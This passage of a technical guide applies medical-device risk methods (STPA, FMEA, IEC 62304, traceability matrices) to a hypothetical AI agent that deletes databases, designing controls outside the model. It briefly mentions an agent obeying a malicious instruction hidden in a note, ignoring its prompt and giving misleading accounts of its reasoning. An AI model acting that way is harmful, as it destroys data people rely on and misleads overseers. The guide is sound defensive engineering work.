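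Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might run a coding agent. They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on failures of individual components, and applied STPA and two related methods instead. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could come too late if an alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. Using one of the other methods, they showed how a company could upgrade the model overnight and leave its monitoring tuned to the old one.

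Both exercises identified plausible problems, but neither showed that the problems occur. Mylius analysed a hypothetical deployment and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no operational data. They also expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same sources.

### How reliable the methods are

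Two teams analysing the same process can identify different hazards. In 2009, teams at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described much the same process and each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type the teams had foreseen. Of the nine they had missed, seven were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. In STPA, analysts consider commands that nobody gives, which might have prompted the teams to think of missed doses, but Shebl and colleagues did not try STPA. The teams also expected most of the failures to recur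 at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The reports are an imperfect check on the teams' estimates because the sample is small and hospital staff do not report everything.

A separate problem with the risk priority number is that it multiplies ratings that show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues give an example on ten-point scales. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 scores 192, and so does one with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8. Adding one point to each severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216, so the more severe failure now ranks lower.

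For the storage-cleanup agent, these results support having two groups make separate lists, then combining them and checking the combined list against any record of past deletions. They also support giving every severe hazard a control, whatever its score. Using a second group adds considerable work, since a typical FMEA in healthcare takes about 96 hours of staff time.

Leveson, who developed the accident model behind STPA, and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons STPA found every cause that the older methods found, along with many more, and took less time. Sulaman and colleagues, however, found that STPA and FMEA gave similar results. They carried out an FMEA of a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes, and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system.

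The comparison covers one system, and Sulaman was an author of both analyses, so knowledge from the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The FMEA also considered faulty interfaces and timing as causes of failure, not just broken parts. The result still gives good reason to doubt that STPA always finds much more than FMEA. An FMEA team that deliberately asks about timing and interactions may find many of the same hazards, and there is no good way to test how many hazards either method misses.

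### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model could provide a cheaper second list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, 29 of them on FMEA and 10 on STPA. Models quickly produced useful candidates, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak controls. Many of the tests used small or public examples, which may have been in the models' training data.

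*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that reduces the risk of omissions. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and a language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The number of unsafe control actions identified still depended heavily on the model. Across three hardware systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, but two developers using different models could start with very different sets of hazards.

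Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool, because a faulty analysis could make an unsafe product look safe. They derived 21 principles for the content of an analysis, such as giving every safety constraint a testable condition, and eight for the surrounding software, such as logging every call to the model. They then had models analyse the tool and counted how many of the principles appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 content principles and all eight software principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together recovered 12 content principles and three software principles.

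This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the prompt already contained the principles and a keyword search counted the matches. With no principles in the prompt, the GPT-4o pair matched six of the eight software principles in one run, more than it did with the full set. An earlier run had suggested that a fuller set of principles improved the count, but Tetteh and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

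Their behavioural test is more persuasive. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 principles raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Specific instructions therefore improved how the model wrote its analyses. No safety engineers independently assessed the output, so nobody has shown that these instructions help the model find more real hazards.

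### Whether to do the analysis early

Some engineers think formal risk analysis should wait. MEDTEQ's *IEC 62304 Software Development Life Cycle*, an article on a medical device engineering website, rejects the assumption that early risk management yields better products. Design is largely trial and error, and as many as 90 per cent of trials fail. If designers have to update formal documents after each trial, they either slow down or write superficial documents, which often remain unchanged until release. The risks also depend on design choices. In a wireless patient monitor, for example, they depend on whether the sensor, the phone or the cloud stores the data.

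MEDTEQ accepts that informal early drafts are useful. In response to the worry about leaving risk analysis too late, it argues that an unacceptable risk is unacceptable whenever the maker finds it. If a firm approves a dangerous design because changing it would cost too much, the fault lies in how the firm makes decisions.

Part of the reply is that a late analysis can still lead to a fix, as it did in the FDA's X-ray example, but an expensive one. Mylius cites evidence that software defects cost more to fix later in development. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and neither the pilot nor the evidence on defects compares similar products, some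 analysed for hazards early and others late. MEDTEQ's case rests on engineering experience and has no such comparison either.

Agents also differ from devices in a way that weakens MEDTEQ's argument. A prototype infusion pump on a laboratory bench is not connected to a patient, but a prototype storage-cleanup agent with the company's real credentials can delete a real database the first time it runs. The developer therefore needs at least a short analysis of HAZ-1 before giving the agent permission to delete anything, even if the rest of the design will change every week.

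MEDTEQ is right that the analysis must match the product that people finally use. In its example, the designers of a surgical laser add a start-up safety check in the seventh version but have largely forgotten it by the tenth, so the final tests could easily omit it. For the storage-cleanup agent, the developer can draft a rough analysis before the first live connection and complete it after settling the tools, permissions and model. If the developer later adds a tool that renames databases, the STPA must also cover that command, using the same four questions.

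## Putting risk controls outside the model

After identifying HAZ-1, the deletion of a database in use, the developer of the storage-cleanup agent can most easily respond by adding a line to the prompt that forbids it. This is a weak safeguard against losing the payroll, because agents do not reliably follow their instructions, as Li and colleagues found. Device makers also have to decide how far to rely on software behaving correctly. IEC 62304, the standard for device software, gives them an incentive to limit the damage from outside the software, because doing so can reduce the documentation they have to produce.

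### Safety classes

IEC 62304 puts software into one of three safety classes according to the harm it could cause. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, describes the classes as they have stood since 2015:

| Class | Harm the software could still cause, allowing for controls outside it | What the maker must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or the remaining risk is acceptable | Requirements, system tests and release |
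| B | Injury, but not serious injury | The same, plus the architecture and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
| C | Serious injury or death | The same, plus the detailed design of each part |

Software counts as class C until someone classifies it. The Johner Institute considers most arguments over whether software is class B or class C a waste of time, because professional developers would produce a detailed design anyway. It advises manufacturers to work to class C throughout.

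A control outside the software can lower the software's safety class. If a machine is shaped so that its moving arm cannot trap a finger, a software fault cannot cause that injury. The 2006 edition gave credit only for hardware controls like this one, and only by one class. Warnings, training and a doctor's review did not count, according to *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) from Team-NB, an association of the European bodies that certify devices. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) then made the classification depend on risk. The Johner Institute's examples of outside controls now include a second, independent software system on its own hardware, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. A monitoring program inside the same software system can reduce the risk but cannot lower the class.

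Taken literally, the scheme would put the storage-cleanup agent in class A, because losing invoices injures nobody. A company that borrows the classes has to redefine them. It could, for example, reserve class C for the loss of data it cannot replace and class B for interruptions that staff can undo. The agent would then start in class C.

The current edition of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a 2025 draft of the second edition had drawn almost 1,500 comments, that another draft was due, and that publication might not come until 2029. The new edition would replace the three classes with two levels, with B and C sharing the upper one, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Makers cannot yet claim conformity with the new edition (IntuitionLabs, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, 2026).

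### Assuming that the software will fail

The 2006 edition required makers to assume a 100 per cent probability of failure for any software whose failure could lead to a hazard. The committee made this rule because experts had no agreed statistical method for estimating how often software fails. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for bearings by running a thousand identical ones until they wear out. A software bug, however, causes the same error every time it is triggered, so its failure rate depends on how often the triggering input occurs.

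Many makers applied the rule to every risk estimate, which leads to absurd results. The Johner Institute gives the example of a program that displays a patient's medication. If it is assumed to fail every time, it would almost always show the wrong drug, and no maker could justify selling it. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, says the assumption was meant only for choosing the safety class. The 2015 amendment makes this explicit, so makers may use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk. Medical Device HQ's *Risk control measures in medical device software* notes that even if the software is certain to fail, harm is not certain, because something may still stop the failure from reaching the patient.

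The rule is most useful for examining a design. BSI's *Medical device software*, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software, describes much of the work as tracing the events that lead to harm and finding points where they can be interrupted. For the storage-cleanup agent, the developer assumes that the model has just sent a command to delete the live payroll database and asks what happens next. If nothing would stop the command from deleting the data, the design is unsafe, however rarely the model would send it.

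The original reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to a language model. A developer can run the agent thousands of times on copies of databases and count its mistakes, but the count applies only to those copies and that version of the model.

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which another program can intercept before they take effect. The Johner Institute objects that outside controls do not work for standalone software, meaning software that is itself a product and not part of a machine. The objection is reasonable for a program that only displays advice, since there may be nothing between the screen and the person reading it.

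### The order of preference

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in three levels. Makers should choose a safe design where they can, then protective measures, and then information for users.

A safe design removes the hazard or greatly reduces it. The developer could leave out the delete tool, so that the agent only produces a list for staff to act on, or have the tool move databases into a holding area where anyone on the infrastructure team can restore them. A protective measure leaves the dangerous action possible but guards it, for example with a program that refuses certain deletions. Information for users might be a staff handbook page warning that the agent can misjudge databases that people open only once a year.

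The ranking reflects how much each control depends on someone acting correctly. An agent with no delete tool cannot delete anything, even if nobody is paying attention, while a handbook helps only if people read it and remember it when they need it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is most like the handbook, but it depends on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to prevent.

The drawbacks of safe design sometimes outweigh its benefits. Without a delete tool, staff would have to do every deletion themselves, and the company wanted an agent largely to avoid that work. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the tool and add safeguards.

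### RC-1 and its arithmetic

RC-1 permits a deletion only if the database is marked expired and has a restorable snapshot. A small program outside the model enforces both conditions. The agent has no permission to delete anything directly, so its command goes to this program, which has that permission. The program checks the mark and the snapshot, then either deletes the database or refuses and records the refusal. It never reads the agent's reasons, so it applies the same conditions when the model has misread a project note or followed a malicious instruction hidden in one.

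RC-1 works only if the agent cannot set the "expired" mark. The database's owner or the infrastructure team has to set it. RC-1 also has to treat a snapshot as "restorable" only after a person or program has restored it and checked the contents, because a snapshot tool can report success without saving a copy.

RC-1 does not enforce the 30-day rule in REQ-1. For example, an owner might mark a database expired in June, and a colleague might connect to it in July. The simplest fix is for the same program to read the connection log just before each deletion.

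The developer should decide early which program has permission to delete, because moving that permission later means rebuilding the connections between the agent and its tools. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) likewise calls architectural decisions extremely important for effective risk controls.

The agent runs 26,000 times a year and, at the rate of one in 1,000 assumed earlier, attempts 26 wrong deletions. If the check wrongly allows one in 1,000 of those attempts, 0.026 wrong deletions a year get through (26 × 1/1,000), or about one every 38 years.

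Both rates are assumptions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, suggests as a rule of thumb that new software, developed by the rules and with nearly all of its code tested, should fail in at most one use in 100, and that software proven in service should fail at most a tenth as often. By that rule, one in 1,000 seems optimistic for a new check. If the check failed one time in 100, the company would lose a database about every four years.

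The check is much easier to test than the model because its two conditions can combine in only four ways. A tester can try all four, along with cases where the mark or the snapshot record is missing.

If the model attempted a wrong deletion on every run, as the developer would have to assume under the 2006 rule, the same check would let through 26 wrong deletions a year. The low figure of 0.026 therefore still depends on the model being right most of the time.

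### When one cause defeats both

Like the earlier estimate for snapshots, this one assumes that the two failures are independent, but the same cause could produce both. Suppose an administrator closes a project and runs a script that marks all its databases expired, including one that the accounts department still uses. The model infers from the mark that nobody needs the database and tries to delete it. The check is also based on the mark, so it allows the deletion, even though both the model and the check are working as designed.

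Let *s* be the share of the model's wrong attempts that come from a cause that also defeats the check. The check stops none of these, and it lets through one in 1,000 of the rest. The number of wrong deletions a year is then

26 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1/1,000]

| Share of wrong attempts with a shared cause | Wrong deletions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.052 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.29 |
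| 1 in 20 | 1.3 |

If one wrong attempt in 20 has a cause that also makes the check fail, the company loses more than one database a year, about 50 times the original estimate. Reducing the check's other failures a thousandfold would hardly change this. The developer would do better to look for what the model and the check have in common.

Device makers use "segregation" to mean keeping parts of a system from affecting each other in unintended ways. Team-NB lists several things a maker should demonstrate that apply well to RC-1. Software that is not safety-related must be unable to change safety data, so the agent must have no permission to edit the "expired" mark or the snapshot records. Such software must not prevent the safety function from running on time, so a flood of requests from the agent must not make the check time out and approve by default. It must also be unable to alter the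 safety software or corrupt the environment they share, so the check should run under a separate account, and preferably on a separate machine.

Segregation does not remove the shared "expired" mark, because the check has to read it. The developer could have the check consult a source the model does not use, such as the accounts department's own list of the systems it needs. A second language model would be a poor check if it read the same notes, because a misleading note could cause both models to err.

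The 2006 edition also required a protective system to have the same class as the hazard it guards against. Under the company's adapted classes, the RC-1 program would be class C and need a detailed design. That requirement is reasonable because a developer can write a detailed design for a short program with two conditions, but not for the model.

### The foundation model as software of unknown provenance

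Device software almost always contains parts that somebody else wrote for another purpose, such as an operating system. IEC 62304 calls such a part software of unknown provenance, or SOUP, and accepts that the device maker cannot document how it was developed. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a statement by the British regulator, concluded that many open-source language models would probably count as SOUP when another company builds them into a device. The regulator warned that the necessary documents might not exist or might be outside the device maker's control, but gave no exemption for that reason.

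The maker of a device containing SOUP may skip the detailed design and coding steps for that part, but Team-NB says the remaining steps still apply. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) sets out the specific duties and argues that they cover third-party machine-learning models, including those a supplier runs as an online service. The table applies the main duties to the model inside the storage-cleanup agent. The middle column describes what commercial suppliers typically publish.

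| What the maker must have | What a model supplier can provide | What the agent's developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Stated functional and performance requirements | General capabilities and benchmark scores | What this job needs, such as finding the latest connection date in a usage record |
| Stated hardware and software needs | Input limits and interface instructions | Little else |
| A review of known defects | General weaknesses and notices of outages | A record of the model's errors on this company's data |
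| Evidence that the part works in this product | Results of the supplier's own tests | Representative tests of the model inside the agent |
| A register of SOUP components | A model name and version | The version used in each run |

Known defects are the biggest difficulty. An ordinary software library might have a listed defect, such as version 2.3 misreading dates with two-digit years. The developer can check whether its product uses such dates and, if it does, convert them before they reach the library. A model supplier's warning that the model sometimes states falsehoods applies to every possible use, so the developer can neither rule out the defect nor work around it.

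Stirbu and colleagues want the supplier's documents to cover at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions it produces, in enough detail for the maker to control the risks. Suppliers of leading commercial models keep much of this confidential. Team-NB's example procedure for choosing SOUP is stricter. For a class B or C component, the maker audits the supplier, on site or by questionnaire, and rejects the component if the supplier does not meet the criteria. A major AI developer is unlikely to agree to such an audit by a small company.

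The 2015 amendment states that a complete device software system cannot be SOUP. Applied to agents, the same rule would prevent a developer from calling the whole agent SOUP. The instructions, tools, permissions and RC-1 are the developer's own work, so the developer can document them fully even if the supplier discloses little about the model.

### Human approval as a control

Many developers would rather have a person approve each deletion than build an automated check. Doshi and colleagues included user confirmation as one of their four enforcement tiers, and the amended standard appears to allow it. The Johner Institute adds that the maker must verify that a human check works, usually through usability tests.

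If every run of the storage-cleanup agent proposes one deletion, a reviewer receives 500 requests a week. Reviewing them at a minute each takes more than eight hours. Only about one request every two weeks is wrong, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after a long run of harmless ones, is a predictable response to this workload. A reviewer who still caught nine in ten wrong requests would let through 2.6 wrong deletions a year, a hundred times as many as RC-1 would under the original assumptions.

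The reviewer may also share the agent's error. Team-NB gives an example in which software flips a medical image, the doctor mistakes left for right, and the patient loses the wrong leg. The doctor could have caught the error but relied on the flipped image. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "duplicate of the archive, unused since March" will probably approve the deletion, even if the agent has confused two databases. An approval screen should therefore take its facts directly from the connection log, not from the agent's summary.

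Approval works better when requests are rare and the reviewer knows something the records do not show. Under REQ-4, the infrastructure team already receives the cases with missing records or no registered owner. If these make up one run in 50, the team receives ten a week and can investigate each one. The developer can test the reviewers by adding requests known to be wrong, made against copies of databases, and counting how many they approve.

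### What narrow permissions cost

RC-1 also blocks useful work. Suppose the company has 400 unused databases and their owners have marked 120 of them expired. The agent can delete at most those 120, and the company keeps paying to store the other 280. Many of the 280 probably belong to people who have changed jobs or left, and the company most needs help with those.

The agent can still be useful if its main job is to find databases that may be obsolete and ask someone to decide. For each one, the agent can find the current head of the department that created it and ask that person to mark it expired. The agent could still meet REQ-5, which concerns how many unused databases it identifies, not how many it deletes. The process will be slower, since answers about some of the 280 databases will take weeks and others will never come.

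This arrangement also makes false messages from the agent more dangerous. A department head who believes one may mark a live database as expired, and RC-1 will then allow its deletion.

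## Tracing requirements to hazards, controls and tests

The storage-cleanup agent now has requirements, a hazard analysis and a program that blocks some deletions. In most companies these sit in separate files, so it is hard to tell whether every hazard has a control and every control has a test. A traceability matrix puts them in one table. FDA guidance on software submissions has asked device makers for traceability that links design, implementation, testing and risk management, according to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk.

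### Building and reading the matrix

The developer gives each requirement, hazard, control and test a permanent label and starts a row for each requirement and the hazard it addresses. The remaining cells stay blank until the control or test exists. Each filled cell is a trace link, a recorded connection between two items. Three rows of the agent's matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Hazard | Risk control | Parts involved | Test |
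|---|---|---|---|---|
| REQ-1: never delete a database that has had a connection in the past 30 days | HAZ-1: deletion of a database in use | RC-1: allow a deletion only if the database is marked expired and has a restorable snapshot | Deletion program, agent's permissions | TEST-1: request deletion of recently used databases and check that they all survive |
| REQ-2: take a snapshot before every deletion and keep it for 90 days | HAZ-2: erasure of the last copy of data somebody needs | *(blank)* | Snapshot tool, storage settings | TEST-2: check that a snapshot exists before each deletion and still restores on day 90 |
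| REQ-4: refer the case to the infrastructure team if usage records are incomplete or the database has no registered owner | HAZ-1 | RC-2: an instruction to stop and refer such cases | Agent's prompt | TEST-4: remove the records or the owner's name and check that the agent refers the case |

The second row has a gap because nothing stops the storage system from erasing the only copy of the figures that the accounts department needs in December. A team that looked only at test results would miss this, since the system keeps snapshots for 90 days, as REQ-2 requires, and TEST-2 passes. The developer has to add a control or record why the company accepts the risk.

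Reading the matrix from right to left can also reveal functions that nobody required. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends matrices that work in both directions partly for this reason. Suppose the developer, while fixing a bug, let the agent edit access lists and forgot to withdraw the permission. A reviewer who starts from the permission will find no row that mentions it, so either the matrix lacks a requirement or the agent has a permission it doesn't need. An agent can decide to use any tool it has, whereas an unnecessary function in ordinary software may never run.

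A matrix can also record where each requirement came from. A developer who wants to cut the 30 days in REQ-1 to 14 should know that the period came from a commercial tool and not from the accounts department. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, by Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues, draws on 67 papers and interviews with ten practitioners to identify 13 uses for links between requirements and their sources, including finding out why a requirement exists and who can answer questions about it. The paper collects benefits that people reported or expected but does not measure them, and it notes that practitioners often think the links take more effort than they are worth.

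A matrix can be full even when the hazard analysis is incomplete. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses could have given every hazard on their lists a control and a test, and their matrix would still have had no row for the most common kind of incident.

### What breaks when the component is a neural network

In ordinary software, a developer can link REQ-1 to the function that compares the last connection date with today's date, and a reviewer can read that function. A language model has no such function. Training sets all its weights together, and nobody can point to the ones that make it refer a case with missing records. Developers can therefore link an agent's requirements to prompts, permissions, outside programs and tests, but not to any part of the model itself.

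A link to a prompt is weaker evidence than a link to code. For REQ-4, a reviewer can confirm that the prompt contains the instruction but not that the model will follow it. The only evidence that it does is TEST-4, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many times the test was run. For REQ-1, the reviewer can read the deletion program as well as the test results.

The effects of a change are also harder to contain. If the developer edits the deletion program, the matrix shows which rows name it and which tests to repeat, but if the supplier updates the model, every row that relies on the model's judgement comes into question. Even a small edit to the prompt can affect many rows. For example, an instruction to be brief might lead the agent to skip the referral that REQ-4 requires, even though the matrix doesn't link the two.

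A programmer can delete a function that has no requirement, but a developer cannot list everything a language model can do and remove the behaviour that nobody asked for. The nearest substitute is to limit the agent's permissions. The developer should therefore link each severe hazard to at least one permission or piece of ordinary software, where a reviewer can check the connection by reading it.

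### Design-time links and run-time records

The matrix describes the agent's design but doesn't record what the agent does in use. For that, the company needs a record of each run, with the agent's instructions, tool calls, results and messages. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reviews 71 works on such records and how to use them. Some systems use the information to block an action before it happens, while others help people investigate afterwards. The table compares both with the matrix.

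| Method | When it works | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability matrix | Before the first run | HAZ-2 has no control |
| Check on each action | During a run, before the deletion | This database has no restorable snapshot |
| Review of the run-time record | After the deletion | The agent acted on half a usage log |

Run-time records contain evidence of very different quality. Suppose the agent deletes a live database, and the record shows that the usage-record tool returned half a log shortly before the delete command. The company can rely on the record of both events because the software around the model logged them. It can only infer that the half log caused the deletion. To test that inference, an investigator would have to rerun the agent with the complete log, probably several times, and see whether it still deleted the database. The agent's own explanation is the weakest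 evidence, since Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

They also separate what influenced a decision from what justified it. The partial log may have led the agent to delete the database, but it was not good evidence that the database was idle. A chronological list of events would not make this distinction, so a person or another program has to add it.

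Anyone relying on an agent's record also has to trust whoever holds it, because the systems in the survey were not described as protecting their records against later alteration, for example with digital signatures. This matters if a customer disputes a deletion and the company that built the agent keeps the only log of it. Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to action. They found papers by following citations from 15 chosen works, so they may have missed some. Most of the unrefereed papers in their collection are about blocking actions and logging runs.

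The two kinds of tracing work better together. If the deletion program writes "RC-1" in the log whenever it refuses a request, a reviewer can trace the refusal to the hazard it was meant to prevent. If an incident matches no hazard in the matrix, the developer can add a row for it.

### Whether trace links help developers

Trace links take time to make and maintain, and for years their advocates had no published measurement of their benefit. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports a controlled experiment in which 71 people redid real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that programming skill would matter less than understanding what to change.

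With the links, people worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. The experiment is good evidence that links help people find their way around unfamiliar code. It did not measure how much work it took to create the links, or whether they help anyone notice a missing safeguard. The tasks involved conventional software, so the result applies more directly to the RC-1 program than to a prompt.

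In *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (2015), Mäder also describes a follow-up study with Patrick Rempel of medium and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a particular development activity, then compared this with the component's number of defects. They found a significant relationship, which Mäder presents as evidence that traceability improves quality.

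The comparison does not establish that conclusion. Developers who carefully link their work may also test it carefully, and the testing could account for the lower defect rate. A complicated component may be both harder to link and easier to get wrong. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as a component's size, but rarely for how conscientious its developers were. To isolate the effect of linking, they would need to assign complete links to some components and not others, then compare the defect rates.

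There is even less evidence from companies. In *When Traceability Goes Awry*, Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022) say they know of no empirical evidence from industry for the common claim that software projects need traceability to succeed. They cite a review in which only 16 per cent of the studies had evaluated traceability in an industrial setting.

### Gaps in real projects

Device makers have to supply trace links whether or not they find them useful, and many supply poor ones. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones et al., 2013) examined ten submissions to the FDA and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to judge the products' safety promptly. All the makers had tried to follow the agency's guidance. Even so, almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, according to the research seminar report *Software and Systems Traceability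 for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam et al., 2015). The problems included missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail. For instance, a link from a hazard to an entire test report leaves the reviewer to guess which test matters.

Ten submissions are a small sample, and the makers were working to guidance from 2005, which the FDA replaced in June 2023. But Rempel and colleagues found similar gaps in 2014 when they compared seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries with the guidelines for those fields.

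Cleland-Huang blames regulators as well as manufacturers. Regulators ask for links between almost every pair of document types, with weak justification. Manufacturers often add the links late and just for compliance, and they deliver only part of what the rules require. Regulators tend to accept this, so manufacturers do it again. A company that adopts a traceability matrix voluntarily can avoid the excessive demands, but it has no outside reviewer to notice if someone fills in the whole table the week before release.

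Links also gradually go out of date as the software changes, and people make mistakes in them that often go undetected (Rempel, 2016, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*). Both problems weaken the arguments that rely on the links. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) attributes the difficulty of keeping a safety case current to the separation between safety analysis and development. If one team maintains the storage-cleanup agent's hazard list and another changes its tools, the matrix may soon no longer match the agent.

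Missing links between requirements and tests hindered a study by Fucci and colleagues at a large telecommunications company. The company's testers put a lot of effort into quality but did not see it reflected in the finished products. To find out why, the researchers wanted to compare business requirements that worked well with troublesome ones, along with the tests and defect reports for each. The company had plenty of data, including specifications of 20 to 40 pages each, but it kept requirements, defect reports, manual tests and automated tests in separate systems. Everyone had assumed that links connected the requirements to the tests, but most did not exist. Reconstructing them took a long time and was usually impossible, and the project stopped before the researchers could try a solution.

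The case shows that a team may discover these links are missing only when it needs them to investigate something else, and by then it may be too late to rebuild them. It does not show that a product fails without them, because the company had been selling software that lacked them.

Cleland-Huang thinks it is better to create links during ordinary work and concentrate them on hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims. The storage-cleanup agent's developer could put the label REQ-1 in the test file and have a short script reject any release in which a hazard lacks a control or a control lacks a test. The script would catch missing entries but would not check whether existing entries are correct.

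### Recovering missing links with language models

A company that never kept a matrix could ask a language model to reconstruct one. Researchers score such attempts on recall (the share of true links the method finds) and precision (the share of its proposed links that are true).

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested prompts for finding trace links, using eight models from 2024 and four collections of documents. The links were of several kinds, including requirements to regulations and use cases to test cases. The method beat earlier ones on a combined score that gives recall more weight than precision. The paper proposes using it to produce candidate links for people to review, not to replace the reviewers.

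*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using GPT-5 to link requirements to code in three programs, for tourism, healthcare and drones. In the older method, a search tool picks the 20 code files most similar to a requirement, and the model judges each one. On average, this method found 42.3 per cent of the true links, and 43.6 per cent of the links it reported were correct. It misses files that implement a requirement in different words, because the search tool never passes them to the model.

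Banerjee and colleagues instead gave the model all the code at once and told it to prefer false links to missed ones. Recall rose to 80.9 per cent, but precision fell to 17.8 per cent. They also had two copies of the model argue for and against each link while a third decided, which gave 71.0 per cent recall and 24.5 per cent precision. The results for the healthcare program, which has 286 true links among 29,606 possible pairs, give an idea of the work left for a reviewer:

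| Method | True links found | True links missed | False links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then judge each file | 137 | 149 | 304 |
| One agent reads all the code | 245 | 41 | 1,874 |
| Two agents debate, a third decides | 227 | 59 | 1,286 |

With the single agent, a person would have to check 2,119 proposed links, rather than all 29,606 pairs, to confirm 245 links, and 41 would still be missing. The instruction to prefer false links to missed ones explains most of the false ones. With a more cautious prompt, the single agent's average precision was about the same as the older method's, and its recall was still higher, at 50.4 per cent. The study used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so newer models may do better. But all three programs are conventional Java software, so the results do not establish how well a model would link requirements to an agent's prompts and permissions.

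Researchers usually care more about recall than precision because a missed link may never be found, while a reviewer can reject a false one. This makes sense only if reviewers do reject the false links. When nearly nine in ten proposed links are false, as they were for the single agent on the healthcare program, tired reviewers are likely to accept some false ones. The same problem arises when a model drafts other compliance documents.

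In a safety argument, a false link can do more harm than a missing one, because it fills a cell in the traceability matrix that should be blank, and nobody looks for the missing test. When a link is missing, somebody may waste an afternoon looking for a test that already exists.

The first row of the storage-cleanup agent's matrix contains a false link of this kind, because it connects REQ-1 to RC-1, which never reads the connection log. TEST-1 could still pass. If none of the recently used databases in the test has been marked expired, RC-1 refuses every deletion because the mark is missing, regardless of the 30-day rule. The row would then be complete and the test would pass, but REQ-1 would not be enforced.

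The developer can expose the error by writing the test from the requirement, without looking at how the control works. TEST-1 should include a database that has an "expired" mark, a restorable snapshot and a connection from yesterday. RC-1 as it stands would allow this database to be deleted, so the test would fail. After adding the connection log to the program's checks, the developer can confirm the new link by switching that check off and running TEST-1 again. If the test still passes, it is not testing REQ-1.

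## Verifying an agent's behaviour and recording the evidence

TEST-1 now checks whether the deletion program protects a database that somebody used yesterday. It does not measure how often the model issues a command to delete one, because a blocked command leaves the database intact and the test passes. The developer therefore adds a second criterion to TEST-1 that counts any delete command for a recently used database as a failure, even if RC-1 would have stopped it. A few well-chosen cases are enough to test the program, because it always gives the same output for the same inputs. The model's output may vary between runs, so testing it takes many runs and a record that somebody else can check.

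### What a verification record contains

The FDA's software guidance calls the expected result an essential element of a test case, because nobody can judge the outcome objectively without it. The tester has to write it down before running the test. Suppose the agent tries to delete a database whose last connection was 29 days and 20 hours ago. A tester who hasn't done this might decide that the time is close enough to the 30-day threshold, and would be more tempted to do so after thousands of runs.

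The test protocol sets the cases, the number of runs, the pass mark and the exact configuration. For an agent, the configuration includes the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and sampling settings (which control how much the model's output varies). The tester runs the agent on copies of the databases, with no connection to the live ones, because a test can do harm.

During the test, the tester keeps the raw results, including every run's tool calls and the connection log at the time, and notes any deviation from the protocol. If the usage-record tool times out on run 1,412 and the tester restarts the run, the tester keeps the abandoned run in the record because it may contain the test's only wrong deletion command.

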